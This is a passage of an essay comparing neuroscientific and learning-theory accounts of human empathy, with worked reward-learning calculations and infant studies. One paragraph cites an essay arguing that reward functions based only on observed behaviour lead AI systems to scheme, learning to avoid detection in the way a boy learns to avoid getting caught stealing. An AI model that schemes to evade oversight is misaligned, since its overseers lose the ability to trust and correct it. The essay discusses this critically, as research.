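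- Direct association, as when the sight of a friend's bleeding finger reminds a boy of the time he cut his own.
- Association through words, as when a letter about a death brings back the reader's memories of loss.
- Deliberately imagining oneself in the other person's place.

Conditioning is the same process as Aronfreed's pairing. Direct association is close to Millidge's spillover, since the boy's cut and his friend's cut only have to be alike and can happen years apart. Hoffman's list is useful because it allows for both processes in the same child, along with others that depend less on learning.

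Cecilia Heyes gives learning a much larger role. In *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018), she argues that people learn to feel what others feel, and she counts Hoffman among those who think this ability is inborn. Her hypothesis, Learned Matching, is that the brain links the outward signs of an emotion with the inner feeling whenever the two occur together. A crying baby hears her own cries while she feels distressed, so she comes to associate the sound with the feeling, and another baby's cry can then distress her. She can't see her own face, so she needs other people to learn which expressions go with which feelings. They may imitate her, or they may react as she does to the same event, as when football fans all wince at a missed goal.

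Babies get a lot of this second kind of experience. The studies Heyes cites found that Western infants spend about 65 per cent of their waking hours face to face with their caregivers. During this time, the adult and baby match each other's behaviour about once a minute, and 79 per cent of the matches come from the adult copying the baby. Mothers copy anger and sadness as well as happiness. Depressed mothers copy their babies less, and their children tend to be less empathic, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the children's genes or other effects of depression on family life may also contribute to this difference.

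Rats provide a cleaner test. A rat that watches another receive electric shocks will freeze and squeak, but only if it has been shocked before. This counts against the view that the other rat's distress is inherently alarming. It doesn't help us choose between Heyes and Millidge, however, since a rat that has never felt a shock has no bad value to spill over. Rats also respond more strongly to familiar companions, which slightly favours Heyes, because cage mates have been frightened by the same things at the same time, and this creates associations that resemblance alone wouldn't.

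Heyes's hypothesis explains shared feeling but does not yet explain caring. She separates the automatic matching of emotions from the slower processes that shape the response, and she notes that these can lead a person to comfort someone or to make things worse. A woman who catches her neighbour's anxiety may sit down with him or go home. For the learned feeling to become concern, his relief must have some lasting value for her.

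### The tofu and feta objection

Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, argues that value from spillover can't last. Tofu and feta look alike, are both food and can both be eaten with a fork, but nobody who has eaten both likes feta *because* they like tofu. The two taste different, so people form a separate opinion of each. Similarly, eating tofu oneself has something in common with watching a friend eat it, but only eating it oneself leads to a taste of tofu and a full stomach. A brain that can tell tofu from feta can also tell these two situations apart, and has good reason to value them differently.

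He accepts that a small child who loves tofu might like the look of feta until the first bite. In the same way, a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but learning then corrects the mistake.

The delta rule shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a girl's reward model has three features, "hug", "self" and "other", each with a weight of 0. When her father hugs her, "hug" and "self" are active and she gets a reward of 1. After many hugs the two weights add up to 1, and since they started equal, each is now 0.5. Then she sees her father hug her brother. "Hug" and "other" are active, with weights of 0.5 and 0, so she expects a reward of 0.5, which is the effect Millidge calls spillover.

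But she gets no reward, so the error is −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, both active weights fall by 0.05, which lowers the value of her brother's hug from 0.5 to 0.4. Each further observation also cuts the value by a fifth, so after ten observations in total it is 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.05.

Now suppose seeing the hug does bring her a reward of 0.3, wherever it comes from. The value still falls, because 0.5 was too high, but it settles at 0.3.

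| Hugs seen | Value of brother's hug, no reward | Value of brother's hug, reward of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Two | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Five | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Ten | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Twenty | 0.01 | 0.30 |

If her father also keeps hugging *her*, the weight of "hug" partly recovers between observations, which slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. The weights end up at about 0.33 for "hug", 0.67 for "self" and −0.33 for "other", so she expects the full reward from her own hugs and nothing from her brother's.

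The last column counts against spillover even though the value survives. A girl who began with no spillover, and so valued her brother's hug at 0, would also end up at 0.3, because spillover affects only the starting value and the lasting value depends entirely on the reward.

Millidge's argument is stronger if the girl also learns about falls, which bring a reward of −1 when she falls and 0 when her brother does. With only the features "hug", "fall", "self" and "other", no set of weights can get all four cases right, because the weight on "self" would have to raise the predicted reward for hugs and lower it for falls. At best, the delta rule's predictions would hover around 0.5 for anybody's hug and −0.5 for anybody's fall, so a learner this simple would never stop caring about her brother.

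To get rid of the spillover, she needs features for combinations, such as "my hug" and "my fall". Real brains surely have something like this, since adults don't confuse falling over with watching someone fall. Byrnes also guesses that the brain uses about 10,000 times as many neurons to judge whether a thought is good or bad as to judge when to flinch. He is less bothered by flinching that persists, because tensing one's stomach for nothing does little harm, and failing to tense it before a real punch could be serious. So the spectator at the boxing match may go on wincing for years, but it doesn't follow that he will go on wanting to help the boxer.

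### What could keep the value alive

One reader of Byrnes's essay replied that people simulate each other all the time. Other people are the most important part of our surroundings and among the hardest to predict, and each of us already has a brain that is very good at behaving like a human. The easiest way to guess what someone will do is to simulate their situation in one's own mind, which produces some of the same feelings. If so, unlearning might never eliminate these feelings, because each new simulation would produce them again.

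Byrnes agrees that people do this by default, but he thinks value carries over only when the reason for it also applies. Someone who enjoys the way a fork slides into tofu can reasonably expect to enjoy sliding it into feta. Someone who only likes the *taste* of tofu may use the same knowledge to pick up feta, without wanting the feta any more than before. Getting punched is bad because it hurts, and when Ahmed gets punched it hurts only Ahmed. A person without social instincts might think of his own pain, notice that he is safe, and carry on. Byrnes adds that people have submitted to torture for the sake of others, which is hard to explain by a brief unpleasant thought.

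Another reader supported him with the example of a player who has been slowly losing a strategy game, then sees a brilliant move and wins. The player imagines the opponent's dismay quite accurately and chuckles. The simulation reply also seems to get wrong whom people care about. If people cared most about those they most need to predict, they would care more about their bosses than about their babies.

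A more promising reply is that other people's welfare does predict one's own. A small child can't feed herself, and she is more likely to be fed, carried and played with if the people around her are well and pleased with her. Real rewards would then follow their happiness, as in Aronfreed's experiments, and the 0.3 in the table would come from everyday life, without any special circuit.

Byrnes answers that people drop childhood habits once their circumstances change. Driving was illegal and dangerous for him as a child, but he started once he was old enough, with no lingering sense that it was wrong. He also changed his bedtime, his hobbies and his political beliefs. His parents' happiness also stopped being useful to him once he could support himself, so if he had cared about it only because it was useful, he should have stopped caring. Adolescents often seem indifferent to their parents'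 welfare even while they still depend on them. It is also unclear why a habit of being nice to one's parents should extend to strangers, since children who call their parents "Mum" and "Dad" don't go on to call everyone that.

The reader who had proposed this reply objected that the circumstances haven't changed very much, because being nice to people benefits adults too. Byrnes doesn't deny this, but he distinguishes kindness that depends on a personal benefit from kindness that comes from an inborn reward. He says that someone with only the first kind will betray you when it becomes worthwhile. Someone who rejects this conclusion would have to say that kindness begins as self-interest and continues out of habit when it no longer benefits the person. Byrnes thinks adults are better than that at noticing when circumstances have changed, since they don't, for example, wear winter coats in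 the tropics.

I find this convincing for coats and cars, where the change is obvious, but some emotional learning is much more stubborn.

A man bitten by a dog at five may still fear dogs at forty, partly because he avoids them and so never learns that most are harmless. Helping could protect a learned dislike of other people's pain in a similar way. Suppose spillover has given "my brother is crying" a weight of −0.5 for a girl who comforts him every time he cries. Nothing bad happens to her, so the prediction error is positive and raises the weights of "crying" and "comforting" equally, until they settle at −0.25 and +0.25. She still dislikes his crying, and she has come to value comforting him. But this protection lasts only if she helps every time, because the dislike weakens further whenever she hears him cry and does nothing. All children hear plenty of crying that they do nothing about.

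Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, offered another explanation of why people stay kind when kindness stops benefiting them. He thinks that most people learn that hurting others doesn't benefit them, and then adopt this as a moral principle instead of a practical one. Byrnes objected that using a bookmark is nearly always a good idea too, yet nobody considers it a moral duty, and people readily go without one if a book is too fragile. Barnett agreed that people treat only some useful behaviour as moral. He suggested that they do so when others teach it to them in moral terms, and that this tendency may have evolved because it makes people easier to trust. With that addition, his explanation no longer relies on self-interested learning alone.

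Byrnes had already raised the same objection in the comments on Millidge's essay, using chocolate as his example. Seeing someone else eat chocolate doesn't put any in your mouth, so you should learn to stop expecting it. Millidge replied that people do lose a lot of empathy with age and experience. He suggested that where they keep it, the brain may detect the empathic signal and respond with real reward or punishment, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. Byrnes then asked how the brain tells friends from enemies. That is a fair question, because Millidge's account now depends mostly on this mechanism, and his original argument doesn't explain it.

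The disagreement is about what continues to supply the reward. If everyday life does, care should weaken in people whose comfort no longer depends on anyone else's happiness, such as a rich man whose staff treat him equally well whatever he does. Lifelong rivals should even come to want each other to suffer, since each gains when the other does. If inborn circuitry supplies the reward, as Byrnes believes, the rich man could keep caring about his staff as long as he thinks about how they feel.

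## Evolved social drives: sympathy and approval as inborn rewards

Byrnes thinks people care about each other because evolution built a reward for it into the brain. He has to explain how genes could attach a reward to a concept that the cortex learns, which Turner thought very unlikely. He posed this problem in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022) and proposed an answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

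To illustrate the difficulty, Byrnes imagines that Jun tells you Xiu thinks you're cute, and you feel a thrill. If Jun had named Fang instead, you might have felt something different. In the cortex, both pieces of news are patterns of activity among unlabeled neurons. Yet the inborn reward circuits, which he places in the hypothalamus and brainstem, must respond differently to each.

### How the brainstem could tell that someone is on your mind

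Genes can build crude detectors for patterns in what an animal sees, hears or touches. A brainstem circuit that reacts to small skittering shapes is useful even though it will respond to a harmless centipede and miss a venomous spider that sits still. Byrnes thinks nearly all animals have similar detectors for their own species, because they treat each other differently from anything else when they mate, fight and give care. The human detectors would respond to faces, voices, touch and the way people walk. Whichever detector fires, it turns on the same signal, which Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). A simpler name is the "person signal".

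So far the signal only shows that somebody is nearby. Byrnes extends it to absent people with a *short-term predictor*, a small group of neurons that receives activity from the cortex and learns to predict when an inborn circuit will fire. Suppose a girl's grandmother visits on Sundays. Her face and voice set off the detectors, and the predictor gradually learns what else is active in the girl's cortex at the time, including the neurons that have come to represent her grandmother. Later, when the girl thinks about her grandmother on a Wednesday, the predictor fires and turns on the person signal, even though nobody else is in the room. Because the predictor learns this connection, the genes don't have to specify which neurons will represent the grandmother.

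If the girl is daydreaming about a pony when her grandmother walks in, the predictor might link the signal to ponies. An inborn reflex prevents this by turning her eyes and thoughts to whoever has arrived. In Pope and Turner's shard account, a bias towards large eyes serves a similar purpose.

But the girl's thoughts on Wednesday ought to undo what the predictor learned on Sunday. The predictor predicted a person and no detector fired, so the delta rule should lower the weight. If the thought of her grandmother has a weight of 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1, ten such thoughts would bring it down to about 0.31. Byrnes's solution is that the brainstem also controls when the predictor learns. The learning rate is above zero while the girl attends to what is in front of her, so she can learn that her grandmother's empty armchair isn't a person. While she is remembering or imagining, the rate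 is zero and the weight stays at 0.9. *Reward Function Design* (2025) gives a version, which Byrnes admits is simplified, where the predictor learns only when a person is present. That can't be quite right, because the armchair was there every Sunday too, and the predictor would never learn from the times it was empty.

### Reading someone else's feelings

Suppose a woman is relaxing at her desk when her colleague Tom walks out of a meeting with his jaw clenched. Her cortex has a concept of tension, and a predictor has learned from her own tense moments to translate that concept into a signal her brainstem can use. Normally, sensations from her body keep the concept tied to how she herself feels.

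Byrnes proposes that the person signal briefly breaks this link. For a fraction of a second the woman stops attending to her own body, and her concepts of feeling settle on whatever best fits her thoughts of Tom. The concept of tension becomes active and the predictor fires. Because the person signal is on at the same moment, the brainstem can attribute the tension to someone else. The predictor doesn't learn during that moment. If it did, it would soon stop responding to Tom, for the same reason that Byrnes expects ordinary spillover to fade.

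This is a minimal kind of empathic simulation. The woman doesn't have to take Tom's perspective, since associating him with tension is enough. The simulation also conveys only feelings. Her brainstem has circuits for pain, pleasure and bodily arousal, but if she works out that Tom can see a saxophone, it has no circuit that could use that information. Byrnes concludes that inborn social drives can respond to how other people seem to feel, but not directly to what they see or think.

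Her own reaction to Tom stays separate from her sense of his mood. If he is a tyrannical boss, another predictor that works from what she sees will have learned that his arrival usually means trouble for her. She can then tense up at the sight of him and still register that he is in an excellent mood.

People don't notice themselves doing any of this, and Byrnes doesn't expect them to, because people routinely overlook short gaps in their attention. He may be right, but then introspection can't support his claim either, and the evidence would have to come from studies of the brain.

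### From a feeling to a reward

The brainstem now has a signal that somebody else seems pleased or displeased. Byrnes proposes a "compassion / spite circuit" that turns this signal into reward. He sets it out in diagrams, and in its simplest form it amounts to a multiplication:

reward = importance × friendship × feeling

Here feeling is how pleased (+) or displeased (−) the other person seems. Friendship is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. Importance is the jump in bodily arousal on noticing the person, which tracks how much is at stake in dealing with them. If the person signal is off, the circuit gives no reward. With some invented numbers, it works like this:

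| Who, and how they seem | Importance | Friendship | Feeling | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour you like, upset | 0.2 | +0.5 | −1 | −0.1 |
| A boss you like, upset | 0.8 | +0.5 | −1 | −0.4 |
| A rival you hate, upset | 0.8 | −0.5 | −1 | +0.4 |
| A rival you hate, delighted | 0.8 | −0.5 | +1 | −0.4 |

The change of sign would explain why people sometimes enjoy an enemy's misfortune instead of ignoring it. In the version of the shard account that relies on reinforced simulation, the bully needed his classmates' laughter to make the other boy's shame rewarding. In Byrnes's version, the shame is rewarding in itself if the bully sees the boy as an enemy.

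Byrnes says less about what makes someone a friend. He suggests that we may come to see people more as friends when they bring us good things, such as food when we're hungry. A learner's own rewards would then help determine whose feelings matter to it and whether their happiness feels good or bad, much as Aronfreed's account of pairing would predict. Byrnes guesses that the brain has one group of neurons for "friend" and another for "enemy", and that each suppresses the other. The neurons for hunger and fullness in the hypothalamus work this way.

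### Sympathy and approval

In *Social drives 1* and *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds, depending on whether you see the other person as a friend and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to be pleased with you |
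| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

The same circuit also produces approval reward. The person signal comes on strongly when someone makes eye contact or says hello, which is usually when they are thinking about you. The feeling the circuit picks up is therefore often about you, and credit assignment strengthens whatever you did to please them. This reward also depends on how important the other person is to you. Byrnes's nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared that a four-year-old visitor idolised him.

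Some acts bring one kind of reward and not the other. Suppose a woman's brother is miserable and refuses treatment, and she could slip an antidepressant into his coffee. If she expects it to work, sympathy reward encourages her to do it, because the thought of him feeling better is rewarding. Approval reward discourages it, because he and most of her friends would be appalled. Byrnes uses a similar example and thinks approval usually outweighs sympathy. Suppose instead that a teenager mocks a stranger's skinny jeans because his friends all wear baggy ones. Approval reward encourages this, since he enjoys the thought of his friends agreeing with him. Sympathy reward gives him no reason to do it, and a reason to stop if the stranger looks hurt.

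Sympathy reward leads to altruistic motivation more directly than approval reward does. If someone is thinking about a friend's relief when the reward arrives, they come to want the friend's relief, just as the baby came to want juice. Approval reward leads people to want others to be pleased with *them*, which produces a lot of helping, but also flattery, comforting lies and disputes over credit. Byrnes thinks that when someone brings Zoe good news, the rewarding thought is that she will be happy to hear it, rather than that she will think more highly of the messenger. If so, approval reward can also lead people to want someone else's happiness, at least when they cause it themselves.

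People can get approval reward without an audience. Imagining a friend's admiration turns the circuit on faintly, and Byrnes guesses that many people do this as often as 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. He thinks pride is this response to imagined admiration. It would also explain why people may feel uneasy about breaking a rule even when they are certain that nobody will find out. Similarly, someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may feel uneasy despite knowing that it can't get out.

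### Why people don't just look away

A friend's pain brings a penalty, which stops if the friend recovers, but also if you think about something else. Byrnes compares this to litter in a park. You might pick up a single wrapper, but if someone has emptied a dumpster on the grass, you will probably walk to another part of the park. Similarly, mild distress at someone's suffering may lead people to help, while overwhelming distress drives them away.

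Besides looking away, people can escape by persuading themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, is unimportant, isn't fully a person or is doing fine. Byrnes thinks people do all of these things, and he gives indifference to the suffering of slaves as one example of failed sympathy.

One reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* argued that people can't easily unlearn the knowledge they use to recognise that someone is in pain, because they need it for other things. For example, a computer security specialist may need her professional skills to realise that a stranger is going to suffer, and she won't give up those skills to avoid feeling bad. This is a good reason to think the knowledge will last, but she can still avoid dwelling on the stranger.

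Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone ever *does* pay attention to a suffering friend. He thinks approval reward is part of the reason, because people enjoy seeing themselves as compassionate. Anxiety also draws their attention back to what worries them, and there may be separate drives for love and for thinking about other people. Sympathy reward may make people want the suffering to stop, but by Byrnes's own account, other motives are also needed to keep them thinking about it.

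### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Suppose a mother punishes her son whenever she catches him taking coins from her purse. A theft that she doesn't notice is worth 1 to him, and one that she catches is worth −1, including the punishment. If he learns by the delta rule with two features, "stealing" and "getting caught", the weights settle at +1 for stealing and −2 for getting caught. He has learned to value stealing and to avoid getting caught, and further punishment won't change this because the weights already predict both outcomes exactly.

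Byrnes calls rewards like this "behaviorist" because they depend on what the learner does and the visible results, not on what it is thinking. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) applies the same argument to AI systems. Nearly all reward functions in the RL literature are behaviorist, though curiosity rewards are an exception.

Now suppose that whenever the boy steals, the thought of his mother finding her purse empty brings him a sympathy penalty of 1.5. An undetected theft is then worth −0.5, and the weight of stealing settles at that value, so he will leave the purse alone even when she is out. Punishment couldn't have produced this result, because his mother can't punish thefts she doesn't know about. This is why Byrnes thinks lasting care requires rewards that depend on thoughts. The boy could still escape the penalty by avoiding thoughts of his mother.

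*Reward Function Design* gives an extreme example, in which Byrnes imagines being offered a button that would make some aliens suffer. The aliens live so far away that nothing they do could ever affect him. They have no faces and communicate by gurgling, so they wouldn't set off his person detectors even if he met them. Byrnes says he would still care, because thinking about their suffering would hurt him as immediately as stubbing his toe. His predictors learned what suffering people are like from people who were present, and they don't unlearn it when he thinks about creatures he will never see.

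The example shows how a reward could lead a learner to care about things it will never experience. It is less convincing as a description of most people, who respond weakly even to distant people. Byrnes could reply that distant people cause little arousal, so the circuit multiplies their suffering by a small number, but then it should do the same with the aliens' suffering.

### Is a smile detector enough?

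Byrnes shares Pope and Turner's assumptions about learning from scratch and simple inborn rewards, and he agrees that people come to want what they were thinking about when reward arrived.

Pope and Turner disagree with Byrnes about how much social machinery is inborn. Their account needs only a smile detector and the bias towards large eyes. Byrnes's account needs person detectors, predictors, control over attention and learning, a measure of arousal and a way to tell friends from enemies. He also expects separate circuits for play, loneliness, love and wanting others to fear us. His theory therefore requires more to have evolved, and it has more parts that could be wrong.

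The two theories also use detectors differently. In the shard account, seeing a smile triggers reward. In Byrnes's account, seeing a face needn't bring any reward. It only helps the brainstem recognise that you are thinking about a person, and the reward then depends on how that person seems to feel. A smile matters as evidence of happiness, so a mother who knows her son is forcing a smile for a photograph should get no sympathy reward from it.

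This removes much of the difficulty from the earlier calculation, in which the weight on a child's welfare drifted towards 0 because the reward always followed the smile. If the reward follows the child's apparent happiness, caring about happiness keeps predicting the reward correctly. But happiness isn't the same as welfare. A boy who scowls while his father brushes his teeth is unhappy, so sympathy reward penalises the father for brushing them. To have a reason to continue, the father has to think ahead to a painful toothache, or to what the dentist will say about him. Byrnes accepts that sympathy can lead people to make someone feel better now even if that makes things worse later.

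Turner's argument that genes can't locate learned concepts has less force here, because the predictors find the relevant neurons by their activity. His point about people blind from birth is also weaker, since voices and touch can train the predictors without faces. Pope's own suggestion about how genes could pick out emotions is similar, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether evolution built such a mechanism for other people's feelings, which is a question for neuroscientists.

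### Evidence and objections

Byrnes says he is less confident in the later parts of his theory. He considers the detectors and predictors "rock-solid" and feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and the reading of feelings. He describes the compassion / spite circuit as speculative and "oversimplified at best".

The person detectors have the best support, since animals couldn't have inborn ways of treating their own species without some inborn way of recognising it. Byrnes thinks the visual ones are in or near the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that processes vision, although he distrusts the methods of some of the studies. A plausible source for the importance signal is the locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons in the human brainstem. It controls arousal, and its activity can rise and fall within half a second.

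The evidence for the circuit is much weaker. Byrnes cites a 2015 experiment by Márquez and colleagues, in which rats helped other rats by choosing one arm of a T-shaped maze, and a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues, which found that rats free a trapped rat only if they feel friendly towards it. The second result fits the idea of a friend signal, but Byrnes acknowledges that both results could be explained without his circuit. Rats might squeak in a certain way when they are happy, and the squeak might trigger reward directly, which would be a rat's version of Pope and Turner's smile detector. He found no evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to hurt rats they hate, which we would expect if they had a spite circuit.

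As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has identified the friend and enemy neurons. His best guess for the location of the person signal is the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus. The latest version of the theory, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is a preprint that still has "a sketch" in its subtitle. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls his work "armchair hypothesizing" that needs experimental data, especially maps of how neurons connect.

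Readers have mainly objected that people's feelings are more mixed than the theory allows. A friend's success should be rewarding, but it often causes envy. One reader of *Social drives 1* cited a 1988 paper by Tesser and colleagues, according to which being outdone at something important to us threatens our self-esteem more when the other person is close to us. Byrnes replied that envy is the frustration of being reminded of something you want and can't have, rather than a social instinct, and that you could also feel it if a shortage meant there was no juice with your lunch. This explains why a friend's award might hurt, but not why a stranger's hurts less, unless a friend's success is harder to ignore.

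The same reader pointed out that people can feel compassion for an injured enemy, or admire a rival. Byrnes thinks they switch between seeing the person as a friend and as an enemy, perhaps within a second or two. For example, someone who says that Genghis Khan killed huge numbers of people but was a talented leader may switch mid-sentence.

Another reader, commenting on *Social drives 2*, asked how approval reward could have started people punishing those who break harmless rules, such as fashion rules. Punishing someone wins approval only if onlookers already understand it as a sign of loyalty to the rule. Byrnes replied that people first get angry with anyone who makes their own lives worse, as when one sister wants pizza and the other holds out for sushi. Everyone then learns that anger shows what a person cares about, so people can show anger to impress others. He admitted that he hadn't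 worked out how the initial conflict leads one sister to see the other as an enemy.

After several replies like these, the reader who had raised envy said that Byrnes seemed to be adding mechanisms to his model as he went. The reader proposed several tests, including one that would record people's facial muscle activity while prompts alternately drew attention to someone's admirable and blameworthy qualities. If Byrnes is right, their expressions should switch back and forth rather than blend. Byrnes doubted that such experiments would settle much, because researchers can't know what a participant is thinking from moment to moment, and two expressions in quick succession can look like one mixture.

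He is probably right about the experiment, but this is a serious weakness in the theory. If friendship can switch between positive and negative within a second and nobody can measure it, Byrnes can explain almost any combination of kindness and cruelty after the fact. He suggests that researchers could look for the person signal by finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing its outputs, and studying each place they reach. If the outputs went straight to reward, without an intermediate stage that depended on how the other person felt, Pope and Turner's simpler account would look more likely.

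## How early concern for others appears, and how much of it is inherited

Researchers can't yet observe what changes in someone's brain when a friend becomes an enemy, but psychologists can record the age at which babies first look troubled by another person's pain. If babies show concern before rewards could have taught it, the shard account is wrong about where concern comes from. Pope and Turner infer that newborns have no recognisable values, because a value has to be about something in a person's world model, and newborns have hardly any world model.

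### What each account predicts

In the shard account, a child can't care how other people feel until she has some concept of their feelings and has often been rewarded while thinking about those feelings. Concern should therefore grow gradually, starting with the people who give her most of her rewards, usually her parents.

Spillover could begin much sooner, because babies feel hunger and pain from birth. If a baby's brain barely separates her own distress from anyone else's, she should find both upsetting. This reaction should be strongest at first and fade as she learns that other people's injuries don't hurt her.

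Byrnes's theory predicts the least about when concern should appear, and would fit a first appearance at three months or at eighteen months. The inborn circuit he proposes can't work until its predictors have learned from contact with people and from the baby's own feelings. Inborn drives can also mature late, as sexual desire does.

| Account | What the baby needs first | Expected course |
|---|---|---|
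| Shard theory | An idea of others' feelings, and rewards while it is active | Gradual growth, starting with caregivers |
| Spillover | Her own experience of distress | Early upset, fading with experience |
| Social drives | Predictors that have learned about people and feelings | Almost any age after the first weeks |

### The first eighteen months

For a long time, psychologists thought concern began in the second year. Hoffman, who listed the five modes of empathic arousal, believed that younger babies catch other people's distress without knowing whose it is. He thought a child could feel concern only once she understood that she was a separate person. Psychologists usually test this understanding by secretly putting a mark on a child's face and seeing whether she touches it when she looks in a mirror. Children begin to pass at around eighteen months.

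Observations of toddlers seemed to fit the theory. In *The Early Ontogeny of Human Cooperation and Morality*, Vaish and Tomasello cite 1992 work by Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues as evidence that children start to comfort others, such as someone who has bumped her knee, in their second year. But researchers rarely looked for concern in younger babies because the theory ruled it out.

*Empathy development from 8 to 16 months* (2011), by Ronit Roth-Hanania and her colleagues, describes how 37 infants responded when their mothers pretended to be in distress and when they watched a video of another child in distress. The infants showed modest concern before their first birthday, and this concern grew only gradually afterwards.

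Davidov, Paz and colleagues (2020), in *Caring babies*, studied a larger group of 165 Israeli infants and started earlier. At 3, 6, 12 and 18 months, each infant watched an experimenter pretend to hurt her knee, their mother pretend to hurt her finger with a toy, and a video of another baby crying. The adults acted out the pain for a minute and avoided eye contact so as not to invite a response. Coders rated the infant's concern from 0 to 3, based on signs such as a sobered face, a furrowed brow or leaning towards the person. They separately rated self-distress, such as fussing or crying, and attempts to help.

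| Age | Concern (0–3) | Self-distress (0–3) | Infants who tried to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.63 | 0.23 | None |
| 6 months | 1.02 | 0.20 | None |
| 12 months | 1.10 | 0.29 | 14% |
| 18 months | 1.29 | 0.22 | 41% |

At three and six months, the babies also saw two neutral scenes, in which their mother read aloud from a science textbook and a baby on a video babbled. Concern during these scenes averaged only 0.25 at three months and 0.27 at six. To check for bias, a coder rated silent clips of six-month-olds without knowing what the babies were watching, and still saw much more concern in those watching someone in distress.

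The low self-distress counts against the simplest version of spillover. It was no higher than in the neutral scenes and didn't fade with age. A baby's crying should be especially contagious, but the video of it produced an average self-distress of only 0.07 at three months.

Newborns seem to catch crying from each other. *The emergence of human prosociality* (Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt, 2014) describes experiments in which newborns cried when they heard another newborn cry, but not when they heard other equally loud sounds or recordings of their own cries. According to *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, psychoanalysts thought that babies cry along because they can't tell their own distress from someone else's. That can't be the whole explanation if babies respond differently to their own recorded cries. The result is also hard to reconcile with Heyes's view that babies learn this reaction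 from their own crying. If they did, a baby's own cry should upset her most, unless she has grown used to it.

The shard account has a different problem. The man at the fair learned to care through rewards for helping. The infants in Davidov's study looked concerned at three months, but none of them tried to help anyone at three or six months, so their concern didn't come from rewards for helping.

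Early concern also predicted later helping. For each extra point of concern at six months, the odds that an infant would try to help someone at eighteen months were nearly three times as high. A full point is a large difference, since most of the babies scored within half a point of the average. However, a combined score for concern and curiosity at twelve months didn't reliably predict helping.

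### Was it really concern?

A baby who merely copied a pained expression would also furrow her brow. The silent clips show that the coders weren't imagining the difference between the scenes, but not whether the babies were concerned or just copying. Vreden, Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues (2025) accept in *Early empathy development* that a concerned face may be only emotional contagion, and regard comforting as a clearer sign that an infant understands someone's need.

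One study compared 44 infants in rural Uganda with 49 in and around York, England, at nine and eighteen months. An adult pretended to get hurt and then either showed pain or stayed calm and unresponsive. The calm version helps show whether infants are reacting to the pain or only trying to get an unresponsive adult's attention. By nine months, infants in both places showed signs of concern and had begun to comfort the adult, and by eighteen months they were more likely to do so. The Ugandan infants were more likely than the British ones to comfort the adult after an explicit sign of need, but otherwise the two groups were similar.

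This similarity is interesting because ethnographers in Uganda and other parts of rural Africa have described mothers who conceal their emotions and show little towards their babies. If concern depended on how many smiles a baby exchanged with her mother, we might expect Ugandan infants to develop it later. But Vreden and colleagues didn't test whether differences between families affected the infants' empathy. Several people, including older children, also often share the care of a Ugandan baby, so these infants may see plenty of smiles from people other than their mothers.

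*Developmental psychology*, a report from LMU Munich, describes a study of 127 mothers and their children at 6, 10, 14 and 18 months, in which concern emerged only in the second year, later than in Davidov's study. Markus Paulus, who led the Munich study with Tamara Becher, concludes that concern develops through social interaction and isn't innate. The disagreement may partly be about how much concern is enough to count. In Davidov's study, 39 per cent of the three-month-olds had an average rating of 0.5 or lower, so a researcher looking for strong concern would find it later.

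### Mothers, strangers and smiles

If concern grew out of rewards from particular people, babies should show more of it for their mothers than for strangers. Davidov and colleagues did not find this at any age, and at some ages the experimenter received slightly more. But at eighteen months, 37 per cent of the infants tried to help their mother, while only 10 per cent tried to help the experimenter. *The relationship between maternal and infant empathy* reports a similar pattern in 33 infants. Their concern averaged 3.24 for their mother and 3.06 for a stranger, while their helping averaged 2.73 for their mother and 1.70 for the stranger.

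So a child's history with someone seems to have more effect on whether she helps than on whether she feels concern. Davidov and colleagues suggest that mothers have probably rewarded earlier help with smiles and praise, and that toddlers may be shy with strangers. The equal concern for strangers is also a small problem for Byrnes, because the circuit he proposes should respond more strongly to a friend. He could reply that a stranger's pain is more startling.

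At three months, 39.5 per cent of babies smiled at least once at the person in pain in what looked like an attempt to engage them. We might expect this from babies who have learned that smiling at people makes them smile back. But these smiles didn't predict helping at eighteen months, and babies who smiled this way at six months were, if anything, less likely to help later. Later helping therefore seems unlikely to grow out of an early wish for smiles.

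### What toddlers respond to

In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested eighteen-month-olds with scenes like the one with the dropped peg. The toddlers handed back things an adult had dropped by accident, and opened a cabinet for an adult whose hands were full. They didn't do this in similar scenes where the adult needed no help, so they weren't just playing at handing things over. Some children help in these ways at fourteen months, and parents' encouragement may be part of why they start.

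Vaish and Tomasello also write that children between eighteen months and two years old show concern for someone who has been harmed, even if that person shows no distress. They add that young children show less concern for a "crybaby", who gets very upset over a minor inconvenience, than for someone equally upset about serious harm. In the earlier calculation with the delta rule, an adult's concern for a child's welfare gradually gave way to concern for the child's smile. These children seem to care about more than visible signs of distress, so either they learn differently from the adult in that calculation or their rewards depend on more than what they can see.

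The best-known evidence that babies judge how people treat each other now looks weak. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed six- and ten-month-old infants a character trying to climb a hill. One character helped it up and another pushed it down. Most infants then reached for the helper, although neither character had done anything for them. But ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories, repeated the experiment with a much larger sample and found no preference for the helper. *Rudimentary Sympathy in Preverbal Infants* reports a related preference for characters in distress, which needs a replication of similar size.

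### What a baby could have learned

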